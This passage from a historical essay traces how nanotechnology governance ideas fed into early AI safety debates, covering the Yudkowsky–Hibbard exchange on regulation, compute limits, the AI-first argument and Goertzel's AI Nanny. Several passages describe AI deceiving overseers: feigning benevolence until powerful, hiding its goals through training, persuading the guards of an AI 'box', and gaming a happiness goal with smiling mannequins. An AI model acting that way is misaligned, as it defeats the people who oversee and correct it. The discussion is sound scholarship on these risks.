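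Selective support has a practical advantage over a ban or regulation because it does some good even if few people take part. A campaign for a law may achieve nothing until there are enough votes to pass it. But supporting a careful project does nothing to stop a careless one. The policy succeeds only if the careful project finishes first or its ideas persuade everyone else who might finish first, and the Institute was a small charity with no obvious way to ensure either.

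### The Institute's own guidelines

The "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" (SIAI stands for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence) came out alongside Yudkowsky's book in June 2001. They included a numbered list of design recommendations, and several dealt with how an AI should learn and revise its "supergoal", the goal that all its other goals serve. Recommendation 5, for example, was for "causal validity semantics", which meant that the AI should model the process that created it and judge whether each factor in that process was valid. If a programmer made a typing error while describing a goal, the AI should recognise the error and not adopt it as a goal.

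The Foresight Institute's design rules mostly described physical machines. Engineers could give a replicator a termination date or make it depend on a scarce ingredient without the replicator understanding anything. The Singularity Institute instead described how a mind should reason about its own goals, and addressed the programmers who would have to build it. The Foresight Institute also proposed insurance discounts and restricted access to tools to pressure reluctant developers. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in 2003 that the Singularity Institute's guidelines were not a way to make programmers do something against their will.

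One safeguard in the book, the "controlled ascent", somewhat resembles a limit on replication. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, the Alignment Forum's wiki summary of the book, the programmers ask the AI to delay a hard takeoff until they catch up. A hard takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence through self-improvement. A counter forces a replicator to stop, but a controlled ascent relies on the AI's willingness to wait, so it depends on the programmers having already got most of the AI's goals right.

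No source seems to show that the Institute modelled its guidelines on Foresight's, and the contents have little in common. Readers might assume it did because the titles are similar, the Foresight Guidelines had come out a year earlier, and Yudkowsky had read them closely enough to quote them. At least one later description also called the two sets analogous.

### Hibbard's criticism

The fullest challenge to the Institute's position came in May 2003 from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. He posted it to two mailing lists, including SL4, which was for discussing the singularity, the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. Sherman had asked about superhuman AI at the House hearing a month earlier, and SL4 members seem to have argued about it. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) cites a discussion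 on the list of "testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee" as evidence that people working towards the singularity might resist regulation as interference with their research. He probably meant that hearing, although Sherman was only a member of the committee. This is weak evidence of what SL4 members thought, because Hibbard was arguing for the other side and did not quote anyone or say who had objected.

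His main charge was that the Institute had neglected politics. Individual researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but companies and governments would own the biggest computers and decide what the AIs running on them should value. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought that only a strong public movement, with a government agency to monitor AI development, could make these organisations protect everyone else.

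Hibbard also complained that the Institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. A wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself and claim to have followed every recommendation. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint about laws, warning that they would produce code that only looked modular.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within hours, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose: "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also find a fair way to represent the whole species. The hard part was making an AI that would do what its makers intended. Until someone could do that, people who fought over its values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

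He then listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics. Hibbard replied on 11 May and denied holding several of them.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", and intelligence involves understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI | Power also depends on the algorithms, but powerful organisations will get hold of those |
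| There is no rapid self-improvement, hard takeoff or "first" AI | He had not said this, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and giving it a morality is easy | He had never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | They regulate nuclear power, and he had not claimed that regulating AI would be simple |
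| Officials can understand the design choices that matter to society, and conflicts of interest over them matter more than the developers' greater competence | An AI built for profit or for military victory could do great harm to everyone else |

Yudkowsky could imagine rules so simple that someone who did not understand intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them and thought they might be impossible. For now, no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch.

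Yudkowsky's guidelines were very different from what the Foresight Institute was attempting. Safety rules are useful largely because people can follow them without being able to invent them, as a laboratory technician does with a rule about containment. But according to Yudkowsky, anyone who could safely follow his guidelines did not need them. He saw little or no hope for casually interested programmers unless someone could turn them into committed ones. He also admitted that his theory was incomplete, so a government that wanted to enforce it would not have had a finished version to work from.

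The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the dispute depended mostly on speed. Regulation and careful peer review might be relevant if researchers approached true AI gradually, but a hard takeoff would not offer the same opportunities. He expected something in between, and did not find that reassuring. Hibbard, who quoted Goertzel's message, expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He described the Institute and most members of SL4 as favouring AI without regulation. Yudkowsky had already conceded that if powerful organisations merely owned influential programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, and officials could understand the choices involved, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

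### A regulation with a number in it

On 26 May, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met. He asked for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. This was a fairer test than the one in his book, where he had asked for a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI. Legislators pass fire codes because they make fires rarer, even though they can't guarantee that a building won't burn down.

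Hibbard answered three days later, first noting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. His regulation would cover any machine that learned and could exceed a set number of mathematical operations per second, which he guessed might be 10^15. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Its makers would train it to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Most weather models would be exempt because they don't learn, and other harmless systems could apply for exemptions.

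He proposed enforcement through the supply of chips, because few companies can make them, though anyone can buy them. Manufacturers could build a control into each powerful chip that would detect when the chip was being used in a large cluster and disable it unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Governments could also restrict sales of the most powerful chips to certified computing centres. In one version of the plan, chips on open sale would be limited to about 10^12 operations per second, so someone would need a thousand of them to reach the threshold. Police could look for illegal projects through informers, because big projects need many experts, who can quarrel or take bribes.

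The strictest version of the plan allowed only a government project, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. A looser version also licensed private projects, but embedded inspectors in the design teams and put the burden of proof on the designers. International treaties would set up bodies similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

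Hibbard saw some of the weaknesses in his threshold of 10^15 operations per second. He recognised that Goertzel's project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11, or that Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some gifted designers. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in places like a computing centre that ran at 4 × 10^13 operations per second, but the rule would not have applied even to that centre until it became 25 times faster.

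Yudkowsky objected to making human happiness an AI's goal. He argued that an AI trained to look for happy faces could satisfy its goal with a drug, or with quintillions of microscopic smiling mannequins. It would appear to work properly until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn that long-term happiness comes from things like family, freedom and meaningful work. Yudkowsky's argument was stronger, because a machine can learn what makes people happy and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. If Congress had passed Hibbard's draft, it would have written a dangerous theory into law, much as Yudkowsky had predicted.

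But the limit on computing power does not depend on the goal, and Yudkowsky did not address it in the passages that Hibbard quoted. He said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. He may not have meant this very seriously, but the remark suggests that banning a design known to be dangerous is easier than specifying a safe one.

At the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows" and that democracy had "known bugs" that would be fatal if people relied on it during the singularity. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. Hibbard later compared the Institute's attitude to that of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

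### Does the argument cover every kind of rule?

Yudkowsky's case against regulation is strongest if a hard takeoff is likely. Regulators usually learn from accidents, and a hard takeoff might leave nobody able to learn from the first serious one. But a hard takeoff would also make it riskier to trust the researchers, because one bad project would be enough to cause a disaster if its AI took off first.

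The case also assumes that the leading teams will be best able to make AI safe. Yudkowsky himself undermined this assumption in 2003, when he told Hibbard that people with enough computing power might create AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing, but that nobody could produce Friendliness that way. If he was right, the leading project might belong to whoever had the largest computer, and its researchers might not understand the danger.

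Ability doesn't ensure good motives either. Hibbard thought that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that month that anyone capable of building Friendly AI would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off, and would find a way to cooperate. That may be true of such people, but it offers no protection against a company that can build a powerful AI without being able to make it friendly.

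Most importantly, his argument about verification applies only to rules on an AI's inner design, and governments could also control access, for example by licensing large projects or limiting who may copy their software. An inspector can check a licence without understanding an AI's goals. But officials who license only competent teams have to judge competence, which brings back the problem of the review board. A simple limit on the number of projects would avoid this, though it might keep out the most careful team.

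Disclosure rules are closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. He thought people should be free to judge a project, and they can't do that if it is secret. A law could require developers to publish their test results and report accidents without making any theory of Friendliness official. But the results could be misleading. The Institute later warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, and a developer could honestly disclose excellent results from such an AI.

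Limits on computing power are the clearest exception to the argument, since an inspector can count chips. Yudkowsky's own fear of brute force supports such limits, because they would most restrict people who relied on computing power rather than understanding. They would help less against a team that found a much more efficient method, and they would need to cover every country with large computing centres.

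Yudkowsky's remaining doubts are about whether governments would choose sensible rules and whether other countries would obey them. These doubts are serious, but they apply to most international regulation, not just to regulation of AI. They could weaken if officials learned more or if a few companies continued to control the supply of chips.

### From impossible to difficult

Hibbard kept asking how the Institute would stop others from building unsafe AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed a new theory, under which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found it an improvement but thought it still discounted politics. To him, it seemed to imply that the Institute had to build AI before anyone else, although Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense had far more money.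 If the Institute succeeded, he expected the government to take over the project. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), he asked whether the Institute planned to take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how it would enforce its design without them.

By 2010 the Institute had softened its position on international controls. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote only that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce" ("very difficult" in the version on the Institute's website). They still gave this as a reason to concentrate on Friendly AI, but they also wanted research on international cooperation and on how to avoid an arms race that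 the least careful competitor might win.

The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, and that by the time somebody solved it there might be more than enough hardware to run it. If so, limits on computing power would be a poor safeguard, because a new idea could make ordinary computers dangerous. Such limits make more sense if progress depends on very large machines.

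The Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by October 2013, when Yudkowsky described its strategy in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem and he did not expect that to change, so the mission was "just go do it". MIRI has since come to support international limits on the development of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky now argues for a treaty to restrict and monitor large concentrations of AI chips. This is closer to Hibbard's 2003 proposal than to the position Yudkowsky defended against it.

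## Why did singularitarians want AI to arrive before molecular manufacturing?

Singularitarians thought that a safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnological weapons, while safe nanotechnology would do little to protect anyone from a dangerous AI. If both technologies were coming, it therefore made sense to develop AI first. Yudkowsky was arguing for this by 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom soon made it part of a general principle about the order in which technologies should arrive. As Bostrom later acknowledged, the argument depends on AI being just as dangerous whenever it arrives, an assumption that is doubtful.

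### A date to beat

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent, though he thought 2005 would be better. He guessed that, at the rate of progress at the time, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, in 2040. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up.

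He called nanotechnology the "primary deadline" because he expected its development to lead quickly to nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse. He found Gubrud's 1997 paper convincing, though he admitted he had trouble picturing the steps. In an early message quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance" of surviving and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015.

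The Foresight Institute's rules for nanotechnology might have served as a model for governing AI, but Yudkowsky saw nanotechnology mainly as a deadline for building AI. Because he thought people had no time for anything that slowed AI down, he wanted singularitarians to be ready to oppose AI regulation, or to evade it if it passed. He later made a separate argument against regulation, that inspectors could not verify an AI's goals.

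The plan barely considered whether AI might be the catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not afford to be "picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got. He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive first. Programmers could design a crude seed AI in advance and run it on the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would provide, using huge searches to make up for its lack of intelligence. He proposed survival stations in space and a store of AI research in Australia that might outlast a nuclear war.

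### The argument of 2001

By the time Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, he no longer took a good outcome for granted, but he still wanted AI to arrive first. He thought AI was unique among powerful technologies because its makers could give it a conscience. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology would help develop defences but refuse to work on weapons. If such AIs gained influence over research, defensive uses would tend to arrive before offensive ones. A superintelligent Friendly AI might remove the danger altogether. Nanotechnology would not make AI safer in the same way, since even a perfectly controlled nanofactory cannot make somebody else's AI benevolent.

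Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI was "the best challenge to confront first". He also believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he called this "logically beside the point" because the order should depend on how much success with one technology would reduce the danger from the other. It could therefore be right to confront the more dangerous technology first.

He thought that people who found every risk of extinction equally unacceptable would have trouble with this kind of comparison. They might reject a plan with a 20 percent risk of extinction and prefer one with a 5 percent chance of no risk and a 95 percent chance of a 90 percent risk. The second plan's total risk is 85.5 percent.

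### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and AI a 30 percent risk, and that a safe AI would remove the risk from nanotechnology. These numbers are invented to show how the argument works. If AI comes first, people have a 70 percent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both, and their chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent.

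AI first would be the better order even if AI were very dangerous. With a 90 percent risk from AI, the chance of survival would be 10 percent with AI first and 8 percent with nanotechnology first. But this assumes that AI is equally dangerous in both cases. If nanotechnology came first and people used the extra years to make AI safer, that order would be better once the risk from AI fell below 12.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.875 equals the original 70 percent for AI first.

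| Change to the example | Survival if AI comes first | Survival if nanotechnology comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 56% |
| Safe AI removes only half the risk from nanotechnology | 63% | 56% |
| Extra time cuts the later risk from AI to 10% | 70% | 72% |
| Cheap computers raise the later risk from AI to 40% | 70% | 48% |
| Hurrying to be first raises the risk from AI to 50% | 50% | 56% |

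Most of the disagreement about the argument concerns which of these changes is realistic.

### Bostrom's general principle

Bostrom presented an early version of his case at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. According to the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that it might become one of the institute's white papers. In the published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he thanked Treder, Freitas, Gubrud and Brian Atkins for comments, and Joy for discussions. He roughly ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

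Like the Foresight Institute, he doubted that any ban could be completely effective. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, researchers should have vaccines and sensors ready before anyone has new biological weapons, and defences against replicators ready before many independent powers can build replicators.

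Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it would help with many dangers at once. It would speed up all of nanotechnology and so shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence, the gap that had worried Drexler in 1986. His main exception concerned uploading. If uploading were a safer route to superintelligence than programming an AI, it might be better to have nanotechnology first, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

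The Singularity Institute's selective support meant only speeding up the technology it wanted. Bostrom also wanted to slow dangerous technologies, and he accepted strong regulation of assemblers if they came first. Governments would temporarily limit their use, monitor compliance, put pressure on countries that refused to join and, as a last resort, use force. So a person could want AI to come first and still want an international administration like the Center's in case nanotechnology arrived earlier.

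A year later, Bostrom (2003) made the argument more briefly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected people to develop superintelligence eventually if it was possible, so they would have to face its risks whatever they did about nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if they developed it "with great care, as soon as possible". These two aims conflict, because great care usually takes time.

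### Cheap computers

Molecular manufacturing might hasten AI by making computers far more powerful. Yudkowsky thought this would also make AI more dangerous because, as he later told Hibbard, computing power can replace understanding in building an AI, but not in making it friendly. He pictured the intelligence required to build AI as a falling line, with the best current projects as a row of peaks below it. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. If the line falls slowly, the first people to succeed will be very capable and may also understand Friendliness. But with enough computing power, any good hacker might succeed, or someone might create an AI by accident.

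Very fast computers would also let programmers evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it. Yudkowsky thought an evolved AI would be harder to make friendly, and that projects that didn't try to do so would therefore finish sooner. He wrote that humanity might then survive competition among ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

This supports putting AI first, because letting nanotechnology come first to gain time might leave people with less time. But it is awkward for the 2000 plan, which relied on the same computers to run a crude seed AI in an emergency. In 2018, Umbrello and Baum assessed the effects of molecular manufacturing on several areas of life and also counted its effect on AI as harmful.

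### Races and self-confidence

The argument can also be used to justify a race. In the invented example, putting AI first stops being worthwhile if hurrying raises the risk from AI above 44 percent. Yudkowsky replied that safety would not slow a project much. He expected the work on Friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programming effort of the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little speed by skipping it. This was an untested prediction from his own theory. He also wanted the "controlled ascent", in which an AI waits for its programmers to catch up, to be shorter when rivals were close behind. A close race would then leave the programmers less time when they most needed it.

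Governments might be worse at balancing speed and safety. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute examined the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations at the time suggested this was extremely unlikely, but a more formal analysis came only after the tests. Shulman (2011) concluded that there is little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk of catastrophe.

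Gubrud's paper also supports the case for AI first less than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests. Gubrud thought that military production automated by advanced AI could make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, just as self-replicating factories could. A race to build AI might therefore start the kind of arms race that singularitarians feared from nanotechnology, before anyone had a superintelligence able to stop it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point. It accepts that superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of the major problems that rapid progress in AI will cause, but warns that others will arrive before superintelligence does.

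Anyone who is confident in their own project can also use the argument for developing AI first. Suppose a team thinks its AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when the true figure is 50 percent. It will think it has little to gain from waiting and much to lose. Bostrom recognised that a team might make a serious mistake in an AI's goals, or deliberately build one to serve only its creators, but outsiders can't use the argument to identify such a team. The argument is about which technology humanity should face first, and doesn't show that any particular group is ready to build AI.

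Yudkowsky had thought about the danger of giving one group too much power. In the 2000 plan, he wanted the Institute's AI projects to be open source and its accounts public, so that engineers who disagreed with the board could leave and take the code with them. The plan offered the public no similar protection from the engineers. But in a note added after the Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that a private team would design the seed AI and that the Institute did not currently plan to use open-source methods.

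### Two chapters in one book

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky and one on nanotechnology by Phoenix and Treder.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky sorted policies by how many people have to cooperate. He thought policies that need everyone's cooperation, such as relinquishment, were unworkable. Policies that need a majority, such as slowing a technology by law, could sometimes work if their supporters had decades to build a movement. A small group with enough talent and money could speed up a technology without anyone else's cooperation.

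He then repeated the argument for developing AI first. Like Drexler, he thought weapons would be easier to develop than shields, noting that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. He now considered any increase in computing power harmful on balance, whereas in 2001 he had cited the safety of Friendly AI as a reason not to slow computing relative to other technologies.

Phoenix and Treder's chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), separates molecular manufacturing from the rest of nanotechnology, most of which they thought posed no global danger. They discussed risks including economic disruption, destructive global government, "radically enhanced intelligences" and grey goo. They therefore counted superhuman intelligence among the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas Yudkowsky, in his chapter, considered it the best hope of dealing with them.

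They also included a section on reducing the risks. In an abstract for a conference talk on the same subject, Treder and Phoenix wrote that much depended on how long molecular manufacturing would take to develop and spread. Under Yudkowsky's classification, the international regulation they favoured needs support from at least a majority of governments. It may need nearly all of them, because one country with an unrestricted nanofactory could defeat the controls. Yudkowsky's own approach needs far fewer people to agree, but everyone else has to accept the result.

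### When the deadline moved

By about 2009, the expected order had reversed. A Foresight Institute post from around then guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that. The writer welcomed this order. Opponents of technology had compared giving people nanotechnology to giving children loaded guns, and the writer replied that AI could give the children "an adult". Another Foresight essay, *Singularity, part 4*, predicted nanotechnology for 2030 or even 2040. By the end of 2015, there had been no nanotechnological war and no one had built an assembler.

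Waiting is much less dangerous if molecular manufacturing is likely to arrive later. Suppose, in the invented example, that it has only a one in ten chance of arriving during a delay. The delay then carries a 2 percent risk from nanotechnology instead of 20 percent, so even a small improvement in AI safety would make it worthwhile, from a 30 percent risk to anything below about 28.6 percent.

In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still saw a case for having superintelligence before nanotechnology, and added that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts. But he pointed out that the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being equally risky whenever people create it. If they could use more time to learn how to control it, delay might be better. Differential technological development, which he had used in 2002 to argue for getting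 superintelligence early, could then be a reason to slow it down.

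## Who did apply nanotechnology's governance ideas to advanced AI?

Very few people applied nanotechnology's governance ideas directly to AI. Nobody seems to have rewritten the Foresight Guidelines for AI, or redesigned the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's international administration to control it. More general ideas did reach the AI debate, mainly Bostrom's advice about the order in which technologies should arrive. Drexler also approached AI much as he had come to approach nanotechnology, by looking for a safer kind of machine that could do the same work. Kurzweil quoted the Guidelines to Congress, but he doubted that such measures would be enough for AI. Most other writers on AI regulation took their examples from medicine, biology and nuclear weapons.

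### Hughes, Kurzweil and Treder

James Hughes, a sociologist, wanted governments to treat AGI much as they had treated earlier technologies. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) summarised his plan as regulation by state agencies, together with global cooperation. Hughes opposed relinquishment because he thought that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. Many governments have agreed to give up biological weapons, but he thought this was a bad example of relinquishment, because no country had given up peaceful biological research, such as work on vaccines, and none should.

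Drexler had made a similar point about bans in 1986, and the Center also wanted global cooperation. But Hughes modeled his plan on ordinary regulation, which doesn't depend on any theory about replicators or nanofactories. The Center believed that no existing kind of institution could cope with molecular manufacturing. Hughes's plan is closer to what governments did about nanoparticles, when they extended the laws and agencies they already had.

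Kurzweil was better placed than almost anyone to extend the Foresight rules to AI, because he had already described one of them, the rule against replicators able to survive in the wild, as "fine-grained" relinquishment. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, he supported regulation, partial relinquishment and defensive research for dangerous technologies in general, but thought they might be insufficient for AGI. He also thought it might not yet be feasible to find a strategy that would guarantee a safe AGI.

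The replicator rule works because developers can leave out the feature it bans. A replicator can be useful in a factory without being able to survive in a forest. With AGI, the dangerous feature is general intelligence, which is also the reason for building it. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research, so it is hard to say what a fine-grained ban should cover.

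For AI, Kurzweil mainly recommended that society foster good values. He expected intelligent machines to become so closely integrated with society that they would probably reflect its values. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted this, because the values a mind adopts also depend on how it is built. They cited research suggesting that therapy can make psychopaths more dangerous, since some use their improved social skills to manipulate people. An AGI with the wrong goals might likewise hide them and behave well throughout its training.

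Mike Treder, the Center's co-founder, was also managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom had founded in 2004. In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, a post on the think tank's website, Treder (2006) restated the Center's aims. Some of them could apply to AI almost unchanged, such as preventing any single country, bloc or multinational company from gaining a monopoly. But the post discusses only nanotechnology, and Treder's job at the think tank doesn't show that anyone applied the Center's aims to AI.

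### An AI instead of an administration

In 2003 Goertzel thought that regulation might be relevant if researchers approached true AI gradually. By 2012 he considered it very unlikely that governments would ban AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) addressed the question separately for the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and officials that useful human-level AI is possible fairly soon.

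Goertzel and Pitt argued that before AGI's "Sputnik moment", governments would not know what to ban. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests of progress and reached no definitive conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt could not imagine the US government forcing search engines back to 1997 standards, or stopping a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved formula with a better learning algorithm. After the Sputnik moment, they argued, some countries might want a ban, but others would press ahead while diplomats negotiated.

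Goertzel and Pitt also thought that a ban many countries broke could be riskier than no ban. It would slow the work somewhat, but it might also move the work to "rogue nations" and make the first AGI's developers less likely to care about ethics. This resembles the Foresight Institute's argument that a 99.99 percent ban on nanotechnology would fail, but it is a better argument because it doesn't assume that a tiny number of evaders could develop the technology alone. They took their precedents, though, from nuclear power and nuclear weapons. They noted that other countries can often detect a nuclear test from a distance but would find it much harder to detect an AGI project. They mention molecular manufacturing in their introduction, as one of the benefits a friendly AGI might bring.

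In the same year, Goertzel published his proposal for an "AI Nanny". This AGI would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would watch for dangers to humanity, including more advanced AGIs. It would give people time to work out how to build something better. Its duties resemble those of the Center's international administration, but one machine would carry them out.

| | The Center's administration | Goertzel's AI Nanny |
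|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | Governments, companies and information groups | One AGI |
| How it finds dangerous projects | Surveillance and inspections | Powerful surveillance systems |
| How it stops them | Restricted nanofactories and a police force | A large force of robots |
| What people get | Cheap nanofactories | An end to poverty, disease and involuntary death |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely | A fixed period, after which a more intelligent AGI takes over |

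Unlike the Center, the Nanny would not have three branches that might deadlock, and once in control it would not need every government's consent. But somebody would have to put it in control first, and Goertzel and Pitt recognised that it would have to come to power ethically. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt also admitted that it might behave unpredictably, and that an AGI that rapidly improves itself might be easier to build than one that stays within limits. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that its makers would need to specify its goals very precisely, which might be no easier than for an AGI without such limits.

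The active shields that Drexler proposed in 1986 are a closer precedent for Goertzel's AI Nanny than the administration is, because they too were automated defences against a technology that people could not control by agreement. Both plans depend on advanced AI that people can already trust. The Foresight Institute expressed nearly the same hope before Goertzel did, suggesting around 2009 that AI could give humanity "an adult", but Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary contains no evidence that he got the idea from either source.

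Carl Shulman suggested a more modest role for AI as a treaty inspector. Two governments could give a machine unlimited access to their secrets if it could report nothing except violations of their treaty. This would help with inspecting military programmes that governments want to keep secret, a problem the Center never solved. Both sides would still have to be confident that the machine would report truthfully and that the other side had not tampered with it.

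### How often did AI researchers cite nanotechnology policy?

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey gives a rough idea of how much nanotechnology policy had entered the discussion of AI. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had published an earlier version as a 60-page report because it was too long for a journal. The later journal version has more than 300 references and was meant to map the field.

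Sotala and Yampolskiy do not use the word "nanotechnology" in their section on regulation. It appears once in the main text, in a summary of Joy's article. They do cite Gubrud's paper from the 1997 Foresight conference in the regulation section, but for his argument that automated production could make countries more self-reliant and international cooperation harder. Elsewhere, they credit the paper with introducing the term "AGI" and cite it on military uses of AI. They mention neither the Foresight Guidelines nor the Center's administration in the text.

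The proposals they did discuss were not modeled on nanotechnology governance. One was for AGI review boards like those that oversee medical and social research at universities. Another, by the American judge Richard Posner, was for a federal board to review dangerous scientific projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

The most detailed proposal was probably Grant Wilson's treaty. A body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other dangerous research. If they found there was, countries would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. The treaty would also set up ethics bodies for researchers and oversight of scientific publications. Abbott and colleagues had wanted strict treaties on nanotechnology only after serious dangers became clear. Wilson's treaty would allow restrictions earlier, on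 expert judgement alone, though governments might be reluctant to accept a ban on that basis.

These counts show that nanotechnology policy was not a standard precedent for AI regulation by the end of 2014, even in a survey that began at the Singularity Institute's successor. Some people may still have learned from it, because people don't always cite ideas they pick up in conversation, and some of the works in the survey deal with several technologies together.

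Bostrom's differential technological development is the best-documented example of an idea that passed from discussions of nanotechnology governance to those of AI governance. Sotala and Yampolskiy quoted his 2002 definition and explained that "differential intellectual progress" was a later, broader version of it. For AI, this means making faster progress on safety than on capability. But Bostrom had written about both AI and nanotechnology from the beginning, so the idea did not come only from nanotechnology policy.

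Differential technological development is also harder to apply to AI than to some of Bostrom's original examples. A vaccine is clearly a defence, but Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that better communication networks could make an AGI more dangerous by giving it more computers to reach, or could be more resistant to attack. They found the same difficulty with the timing of AGI research. Developing AGI early might be dangerous because nobody knows which designs are safe, but primitive hardware might also make progress slower and more gradual.

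They also included *Engines of Creation* in a list of works on AI "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it cannot communicate freely. They didn't say which passage they meant. The sealed assembler laboratory is an obvious comparison, but Drexler designed it to let information out while keeping matter in. An AI can do harm through information alone, for example by persuading the people guarding it.

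J. Storrs Hall worked on both subjects more visibly than anyone else in the survey. He wrote one of the Center's task force essays, was president of the Foresight Institute by 2010, and published a chapter called "Ethics for artificial intellects" in *Nanoethics*, a 2007 collection. The Guidelines were meant to prevent evolution, but Hall expected self-improving AIs to compete with one another, so he looked for traits that would both survive the competition and lead an AI to treat people well, such as guaranteed honesty and long planning horizons. He also counted self-interest as an advantage, because a creature with no interests of its own is hard to punish.

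Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that this kind of cooperation works only while both sides have roughly equal power. They cited research in which people who felt powerful tended to see weaker people as objects to manipulate. They thought that strong AGIs might likewise cooperate with one another while exploiting everyone else.

### The Foresight Institute turns to AI

By about 2009 the Foresight Institute was sponsoring an AGI roadmap. Between 2005 and 2007 it had already worked with Battelle and the Waitt Family Foundation on a roadmap for molecular manufacturing. That project had several dozen participants and held working meetings at three US national laboratories. The 198-page roadmap set out research paths from existing techniques to more advanced systems, and was also meant to cover policy.

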